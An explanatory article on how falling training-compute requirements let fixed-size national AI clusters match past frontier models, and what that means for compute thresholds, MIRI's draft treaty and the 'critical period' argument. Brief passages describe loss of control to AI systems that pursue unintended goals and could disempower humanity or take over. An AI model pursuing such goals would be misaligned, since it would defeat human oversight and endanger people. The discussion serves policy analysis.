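# Falling training costs in compute: when national AI clusters can match past frontier models, and what fixed compute thresholds then do

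## Training compute, efficiency gains and national clusters

Developers need less computation each year to train an AI model of a given ability, because they keep finding better training methods and better data. A computer cluster that never grows can therefore, in principle, train a more capable model in its third year than in its first. This matters to governments because some own or fund clusters large enough to train serious models, and some have passed laws, or are considering treaties, that take effect at a fixed amount of computation. People disagree about whether such clusters grow steadily more dangerous, and their disagreement is over a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

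### Counting a training run

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by passing enormous amounts of data through the model and correcting its errors. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer uses to train it. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a total.

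A simple multiplication links them. In guidelines for companies that must estimate their training compute, the European Commission (2025) writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. Its worked example is iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, which took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For most language models, training compute can also be estimated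 without hardware data, as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

The choice of which computation to count in C is partly convention. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the computation a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, but excludes evaluations and failed experiments. A developer who had never run any experiments would hardly know how to use the final training compute well, so C understates the compute needed to produce a model when starting with no prior work.

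A reference cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Each chip is close in speed to Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 2.3 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^25 at 50%. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. At 40% utilisation, the reference cluster would need 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

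### Efficiency gains and effective compute

With any given set of methods, more training compute produces a more capable model. Epoch AI defines progress in AI software, which covers both algorithms and data, as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. This progress also means that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model than before. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

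In a well-known example of the sideways reading, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the final training runs of two models released about five months apart. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million chip-hours, and the later DeepSeek-V3, a frontier model from China, took 2.788 million on weaker chips. On the reference cluster, those chip-hours would amount to 128 days and 12 days. An elevenfold saving in five months is too fast to be the pace of the whole field. Besides progress over time, the gap reflects differences in skill between developers and DeepSeek's use of lower-precision arithmetic, which gets more operations out of each chip-hour.

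Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A capability that needs C₀ FLOP in the base year then needs C₀ / g^t after t years. With g = 3, it needs a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. Effective compute is the amount that base-year methods would have needed to get the same result as a later training run. It equals C × g^t, where C is the compute the run actually uses and t is the number of years since the base year. At g = 3, the reference cluster's 90-day run provides 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute after one year and 2.8 × 10^26 after two, with the same chips drawing the same power.

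Some authors give the yearly factor and others the halving time, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. The conversion is

halving time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

so a factor of 3 a year is a halving every 7.6 months.

| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | Effective compute of the reference run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 40 months | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
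| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | 6 months | 20 months | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP |

Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60 (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026), so they cover the whole lower part of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and treats them as nearly the same. The differences are small over one year, but they compound. After five years, a cluster that gains fourfold a year is 1,024 times more efficient, compared with 243 times at threefold.

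All of this arithmetic assumes that better software shifts the line by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, which makes the line steeper as well as moving it. In that case there is no single g, and a value measured on the largest runs would overstate what a cluster limited to 3 × 10^25 FLOP could achieve.

### Catch-up, frontier progress and cheaper chips

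A second reason to be careful with g is that people use it for two different rates, which Scher (2025) separates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One, the catch-up rate, is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates are enough to measure this rate. Scher deliberately counts any help that later developers get from existing models, since they will use it in practice. They can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or have existing models write training data and do some of the engineering. They also know from the start that the capability is reachable.

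Efficiency progress at the frontier is the speed at which better software improves the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. It is much harder to measure, because it depends on the results of training runs that never took place, such as what a developer in 2012 would have achieved with a vastly larger budget. Researchers usually estimate these results by training models of different sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

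Distillation shows why the two rates can differ. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. On a chart of capability against compute, that looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But it depended on BERT already existing, and the usual way of counting leaves out the teacher's compute, as do the European Commission's guidelines. Epoch AI points out that this complicates the idea of effective compute. If nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it does not let anyone use 10^25 FLOP to reach higher ones. A cluster that relied on distillation alone could follow the frontier closely but not pass it. To go further than anyone else on the same chips, it would need efficiency gains that also apply at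 the frontier.

Falling prices for training a model usually reflect cheaper chips as well as more efficient algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates the two with a pair of functions. Spending an amount i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. Training with that budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and the cost of reaching a given performance falls when either function improves.

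Their example is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a roughly 200-fold drop. They also report that the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months, and that the price performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years. Over four years, those rates give a factor of about 40 from algorithms and 4 from chips, or 160 together, close to the observed drop. The owner of a cluster completed in 2017 would have had the 40-fold gain but not the fourfold one, because its b was already fixed and cheaper new chips don't improve the ones already installed.

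### Fixed-size clusters, national clusters and thresholds

A fixed-size cluster is one whose owner neither adds nor replaces chips, so its raw compute per month stays constant. This idealisation is useful because the leading developers do the opposite. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, which Epoch AI attributes to faster chips (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer training runs (1.5-fold). Of these, the owner of a fixed-size cluster can only lengthen the run. For the reference cluster, training for 180 days instead of 90 would double the total to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a full year without interruption, the upper limit, would yield 1.3 × 10^26. Better engineering might also lift utilisation from 40% to 50%, but both gains can be made only once.

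Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, shows how quickly a supercomputer loses its rank if it is not upgraded. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Summit had 27,648 V100 chips in January 2019, more than any other leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and over fifty times Summit's performance. The reference cluster has about a twentieth of Colossus's peak speed.

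Summit was also a national cluster, meaning a large set of AI chips that a state owns, funds or directs and that researchers can use for training. A current example is Alps, Switzerland's national research supercomputer. Its main AI section has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, which makes it about as large as the reference cluster. According to the model card *Apertus 70B 2509*, training the 70-billion-parameter language model Apertus used 4,096 GH200 chips and 15 trillion tokens. By the six-times rule, that is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the reference run. The public sector's share of such hardware has been shrinking, and had dropped below 20% by 2025 in the data that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected, which cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

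A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a cluster size, above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the provider must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary. The reference cluster would cross the current threshold after 29 days. If g were 3 and the threshold did not change, then two years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in a little over three days and stay well below the threshold.

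Barnett expects such efficiency gains to let small, unmonitored clusters train catastrophically dangerous models, and thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if the gains continued for long enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown agree that dangerous capabilities spread as training needs less compute. But they argue that the same gains also improve the largest developers' models, so those developers tend to reach each new dangerous capability first and may have time to prepare defences. The two sides disagree about how much danger a cluster of fixed size adds when it matches a frontier model some years later.

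## The case that fixed-size clusters grow steadily more dangerous

The view that a cluster grows more dangerous simply by staying in operation comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Barnett, sets out the general worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025) contains a draft treaty intended to address it.

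They argue that some level of AI capability is catastrophic no matter who reaches it or when. The compute needed to reach that level falls every year, while existing clusters are hard to find and hard to take from their owners. Each cluster will therefore eventually be able to train a model at that level, even if no chips are added.

This can be written as a formula. Suppose the dangerous level would take D FLOP with base-year methods, and a cluster can perform R FLOP in its longest practical run. If D stays constant, the cluster reaches the level after

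t = log(D / R) / log g

years. To prevent this, governments can lower R, by removing chips or limiting their use, or push g towards 1, by stopping the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI proposes both.

### An absolute danger level

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model may therefore qualify well below superintelligence, since one that can automate AI research would count even if it could do no great harm by itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four sources of catastrophe: loss of control over AI systems, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. MIRI worries most about loss of control. A model that pursues goals its developers never intended, and is capable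 enough to disempower humanity, is hardly less dangerous because another company trained a better model two years earlier.

Critics of this premise hold that a model's danger depends on what everyone else has. A model that can break into power grids does less damage once the grid operators have used a better model to repair their software. In that case D rises as defences improve, and a cluster reaches it only if training efficiency improves faster. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour the attacker however long the defender prepares, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period in which AI systems can attack infrastructure that nobody has yet hardened.

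The reply is plausible for biology, but it does not show that the level D is independent of defences. Scher and colleagues themselves define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and success depends partly on how well humanity can defend itself. A constant D fits best in a world where governments have already halted frontier development, because defences built with the best legal models might then improve slowly while a hidden cluster's models kept getting better. Without a halt, the defenders' models improve too.

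MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows where the level lies. Developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but that measure does not translate directly into abilities such as doing AI research. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI takes this uncertainty as a reason to stop early. Even a large error in D would only delay the danger. If D is ten times higher than someone feared, the date comes 25 months later at g = 3 and 12 months later at g = 10. The argument fails, however, if there is no such level or if the level rises as fast as efficiency does.

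### Falling requirements and existing clusters

Scher and colleagues use a published estimate that the required compute falls threefold a year. They point out that the size of cluster authorities must monitor, to get the same assurance about what people can train, then shrinks at the same rate. An authority that today needs to watch only clusters of at least 10,000 chips would have to watch clusters as small as 16 chips in just under six years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

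Progress can also come in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump while a treaty is in force might give the authorities little warning.

The much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a catch-up rate, so it applies here only after someone has built a catastrophically dangerous model. Until then, the compute needed to build the first one falls at the frontier rate, which could be much lower.

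How hard it is to locate an existing cluster depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Large sites can be detected by their power lines and waste heat, since one H100 draws about 700 watts. Small stocks leave fewer traces, particularly if the chips were smuggled, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably already reached China through smuggling. Responding to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring altogether. The low end equals the whole reference cluster, although chips scattered across many sites are harder to use for one training run.

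Most national clusters are not hidden; Switzerland, for example, publishes details of Alps. The difficulty is getting their owners to agree. Barnett expects some governments to refuse inspectors access to military data centres, and others to stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. A cluster of 10,000 chips in a country outside the treaty would be hard to remove, even though it would be easy to see. The draft treaty provides for sanctions first, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

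MIRI answers that hidden clusters would also lose capacity over time, because chips wear out and their owners would struggle to replace them. But at g = 3, a cluster would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year for its effective compute to stay constant. Scher and colleagues say AI chips usually last a few years, which implies a slower loss. Wear therefore delays the crossing but does not prevent it unless research also slows.

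### How efficiency defeats a compute limit

A treaty built on compute thresholds allows monitored clusters, whose owners may train models up to a legal limit, and clusters small enough to go unmonitored. Barnett describes a separate problem for each.

The compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall below the legal limit for a monitored cluster. The owner could then train the model lawfully, even with inspectors present. Governments can fix this by lowering the limit, because they already know where the chips are and what they are being used for, but a lower limit would also restrict some harmless training.

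Lowering the limit does nothing about a cluster that nobody monitors. Once such a cluster has enough compute to train a dangerous model, governments have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. Methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would bring that point closer, because each site could stay below the size that triggers monitoring.

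In a table of the ways governments could lose control, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. Losing track of existing hardware is only "difficult" to reverse, and tampering with monitoring equipment is "reversible". Barnett gives no separate argument for the rating, but the reason is probably that an efficiency gain is knowledge. Governments can seize chips and replace broken seals, but they can't make thousands of researchers forget a published method, and anyone who has the code can easily copy it. Under MIRI's plan, the list of permitted training techniques would by default include all the major methods known when the treaty took effect, so the treaty could slow further gains but would not undo earlier ones.

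### Why control comes before training

Barnett thinks it would be far harder for governments to control how people use AI models than to control which models developers train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models occupy about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, so they could hold a model that they could never have trained in a reasonable time.

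Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either. During training, developers keep copies of the parameters on many chips at once and regularly save intermediate versions, so even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Authorities would then have to watch what people run, even on very small clusters, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models.

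MIRI is mainly concerned about capability, but it wants limits on compute because developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts and can't measure a model's abilities until it exists. The contrast between training and running is less sharp for models that improve by computing for longer on each question. Barnett notes that dangerous results from this method might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

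### Caps on training and consolidation of chips

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and supervises medium-sized ones. The times below assume H100 chips running at 50% utilisation and doing 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, so they are shorter than the earlier figures for the reference cluster would suggest.

| Limit in the draft treaty | What applies above it | Time to reach it on 16 chips | Time to reach it on 10,000 chips |
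|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 2 years | 28 hours |

The separate limit on further training exists because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using these models, but they think governments could stop people from making large changes to them.

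A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and Switzerland's Apertus took roughly six times as much compute. MIRI set the cap below the compute used for current frontier models, partly because the danger level is unknown and partly to leave room for efficiency gains during the one or two years it imagined would pass before the treaty took effect. At g = 3, that delay alone would raise the effective compute of a run at the cap to between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls it a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

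Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. The owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. A large national cluster could usually stay where it is. But before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, its operators would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code for techniques not on the permitted list. The coalition would also track newly made chips from the factory to a declared site.

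The cluster limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, and they would have to train continuously for two years to reach the training cap. MIRI admits that authorities probably cannot monitor clusters of that size reliably. The limit also leaves little margin if efficiency keeps improving. In 90 days, 16 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of the cap. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), those chips could train it in 90 days 1.9 years after it first became trainable under the cap. At g = 10, the gap would be 11 months. Governments that responded only when a dangerous model became trainable on monitored clusters would have about that long to find the small ones.

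*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by an economist outside MIRI, also finds that a pause weakens with time, using a formal model of two rival powers. In the main example, the weaker power starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the other side could use that time to notice and respond. Installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so by month 24 catching up would take only 5.74 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After month 18.9, that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the price makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

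Gan takes the inputs from a scenario or assumes them, so the dates are only illustrative. The model also depends on a growing stock of chips, but a fixed-size cluster's stock doesn't grow. Efficiency gains would probably also shorten the response time, because they would let a cheating country advance faster.

### Restrictions on research

Caps and inspections do not reduce g, so the draft treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

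Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". In the United States it could also fail in court. MIRI published a separate paper in 2025 on the litigation risks, including First Amendment challenges. The closest American precedent is the rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested whether the rule is constitutional. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also raises the concern that many forms of international restraint concentrate power and centralise AI development.

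Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse in the same respect. They argue that governments that leave research alone must either monitor ever smaller computers or give up control. They also expect that, if nobody stops the race, perhaps one to ten people will end up controlling superintelligence. This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is likely soon. To anyone who doubts that, the treaty has definite drawbacks and prevents only a speculative danger.

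Even a government that accepted those costs might be unable to check that others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to auditors stationed inside companies. But it describes clusters of fewer than eight H100s as "effectively undetectable", and clusters that small were enough to develop about half of the innovations in one sample. MIRI therefore relies more on monitoring people than chips. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and inspectors would notice if a secret project used monitored chips to test new techniques above 10^22 FLOP.

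MIRI guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current pace if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Scher expects criminal penalties and stigma to reduce total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The cap and an unmonitored cluster are 1.9 years apart at g = 3. That interval would grow to nearly six years at a third of the pace, or to 19 years at a tenth of the effort if progress slows in proportion to effort. Restrictions with a few gaps could still cause a long delay.

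Research in countries outside the treaty would also keep lowering the compute requirement. In a post on this objection, MIRI accepts that such research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little compute many years.

Automated research is a more serious threat to these estimates. In November 2025, MIRI assumed that human researchers were driving progress. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but the systems are easy to copy and much harder to find. The estimate of 1–10% also depends on researchers being unwilling to risk prison, and automated research would require far fewer people to take that risk.

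## The case that the largest developers stay ahead and meet new dangers first

MIRI considers when a single cluster could train a dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues instead compare when different developers reach that point. If the biggest spenders usually reach it first, other people will have had a chance to study a dangerous model and prepare before a fixed-size cluster can train one.

### The access and performance effects

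Their model joins the functions for hardware (f_h) and algorithms (f_a) into one, f_c, which gives the performance p that a developer gets for spending i:

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is a real task the model can do, such as solving a coding problem. Capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance improves continuously.

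Both f_h and f_a improve with time, so f_c does too. A developer who spends the same amount next year therefore gets a better model, which is the performance effect. A developer who wants only this year's performance can spend less next year, which is the access effect.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already derived both effects for data, and the same derivation works for compute. Let f(C) be the performance a developer gets from C FLOP, and assume that more compute always gives better performance. With a more efficient method, C FLOP gives the performance that used to take h(C) FLOP, where h(C) is greater than C. Then f(h(C)) is greater than f(C), which is the performance effect. If h is continuous, there is some smaller amount C′ for which h(C′) = C. Training with C′ now gives the performance that used to take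 C, which is the access effect. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years h(C) is C × g^t, the effective compute.

Under the same assumptions, developers rank by how much compute they have. If everyone uses the same methods, the developer with the most compute always has the most effective compute, and so the best model. Efficiency gains can bring a small cluster up to the leader's earlier level, but they can't by themselves put it ahead of the leader.

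DeepSeek-V3 tested this reasoning in early 2025. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on benchmarks, and some commentators concluded that compute had become less important. Heim and Pilz disagreed in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*. They estimated that ordinary progress in algorithms and hardware should already have cut the cost of such a run to about $3 million, so the access effect was enough to explain DeepSeek's low cost. American companies could apply the same gains to much larger clusters. Heim and Huang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that they were glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips rather than 200,000 of the newer B200s.

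### Three developers and a dangerous capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor that spends significant sums without trying to lead, and an individual with little compute. An AI model gains capability X once its performance passes a certain level. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add a more dangerous capability, Y, which requires higher performance.

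| Date | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below X | Below X | Below X |
| 1 | Reaches X | Below X | Below X |
| 2 | Has reached Y | Reaches X | Below X |
| 3 | Further ahead | Beyond X | Reaches X |

The paper's secondary actors are companies, but a national cluster such as Alps also fits the description, because Switzerland spends heavily on it for research without trying to outdo the leading developers. Unlike those companies, however, a fixed-size cluster gains nothing from cheaper chips.

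The example has no real dates, but the formula for when a cluster reaches MIRI's danger level also gives the delay here. If the leader has k times as much compute as a smaller cluster, the smaller cluster reaches X

log k / log g

years after the leader. Colossus has about 20 times the peak speed of the reference cluster. With runs of equal length and equal utilisation, the delay would be 2.7 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 10. Even if the leader had bought no more chips in the meantime, it would still have 20 times the cluster's effective compute. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the warning time without changing who is ahead.

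### Using the interval to build defences

If new dangers appear first in the models that take the most compute, a government can detect them early by supervising a handful of developers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require these developers to test for dangerous capabilities, assess the risks and share what they find. They expect this oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time", but they also expect smaller developers to be able to build the same models later.

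They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the critical period. In that time, a leading developer could use its stronger model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could also restrict things an attacker would need besides a model, such as laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". A government can keep track of how advanced AI has become by watching the largest clusters, but to stop anyone from having a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it must control smaller and smaller computers. Toner thinks such control would be ineffective and a threat to freedom, and would rather use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, improve disease monitoring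 and stockpile protective equipment. Developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open-weight releases, and researchers could do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that take over by themselves.

The AI developer Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The organisations and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

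Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That may be enough time for maintainers to patch the most important programs, but it is hardly enough for every user to install the patches.

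In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, attackers may already have had access to comparable models in April, and the defenders' head start was smaller than Anthropic suggested.

The lead over the next large developer can also be short. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to safer standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They are not publishing the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how far apart they were. A national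 cluster might take years longer to train such a model, but defenders also have to consider a rival with nearly as much compute as the leader.

### Relaxing the model's assumptions

In the simple model, everyone's spending stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and developers use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions.

Growing budgets strengthen their conclusion. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. As the leader's compute grows, a fixed-size cluster reaches each new capability after a longer delay. Suppose the leader's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as frontier training compute has done, and g is 3. A capability that the leader reaches today would arrive at the reference cluster 2.7 years later, but one that the leader reaches a year from now would arrive 4 years after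 the leader reaches it. Pilz and colleagues expect such growth to continue only for a limited time, and the delay would stop lengthening if the growth stopped.

Leading developers also tend to have better methods, and they can keep them secret. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies design their own chips too, and can use them for less than outside customers pay.

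Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether smaller developers could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute by copying them or finding efficient methods of their own. Leaders can run more experiments and can also copy smaller rivals' ideas, so neither invention nor imitation clearly favours smaller developers. Distillation does help smaller developers more than leaders, perhaps cutting the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is limited, and the savings vary greatly between benchmarks. A large breakthrough that smaller developers adopted first could still change the ranking.

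Access to other people's models weakens the conclusion much more. A developer that offers its model as an online service can block harmful uses or withdraw the service. Once it publishes the parameters, it loses that control. Spies could also steal parameters that it meant to keep private. Either way, a state might obtain capability X without training anything, and the critical period would end on the date of the release or theft. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have followed the frontier at a roughly constant lag.

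Further training on a downloaded model could also narrow the gap in compute. In one version of Tucker and colleagues' model, an improvement is like giving everyone the same amount of extra data. If the same idea is applied to compute, a leader with 20 units and a national cluster with 1 might each gain the equivalent of 10, leaving them with 30 and 11. The leader's advantage would shrink from twenty to one to less than three to one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to share the parameters of advanced models only with responsible researchers.

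### Performance ceilings

A leader can't stay ahead at a task once there is nothing left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and more compute now makes little difference. The leaders therefore gain almost nothing from the performance effect, while the access effect still lets smaller developers catch up.

Some ceilings are technical, as when a model has learned everything relevant in its training data. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found this limit only in a simplified experiment. The research suggests that most AI applications are still far from it. Others are practical. A voice-controlled device that recognises ten commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Diminishing returns could have a similar effect without any firm ceiling.

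Pilz and colleagues answer that leaders would still have more compute for running models. Even if everyone's models were equally good, a leader could run more copies, or run them faster, and use them for defence. The argument is convincing for finding flaws in software, because many copies can search different programs at once. It is less convincing where defence depends on laboratory work or on people changing their habits.

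A particular danger may also stop growing long before AI in general stops improving. Once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, further improvement may add little to that danger. A weaker model with this ability would still be a threat even if a leading developer had a better one.

### Domains where attack beats defence

Pilz and colleagues accept that a stronger model does not always protect against a weaker one. Even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also think that how well defence works depends on who is attacking, because individuals are far behind the frontier but authoritarian states could train models much closer to it. Better defensive models would therefore offer less protection against a hostile state with a national cluster than against a lone criminal.

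Some defences take longer to prepare than the interval allows. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because companies could patch their software quickly and a few weeks' notice might have been enough. Developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take much longer. They want governments to start this work before a model with dangerous biological abilities exists.

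The largest developers might not be the first to encounter a biological danger. Training the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. The reference cluster could perform that many operations in 25 seconds. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they recognise that specialised biological models could be exceptions. Supervising the largest training runs would not reveal dangerous capabilities in those models.

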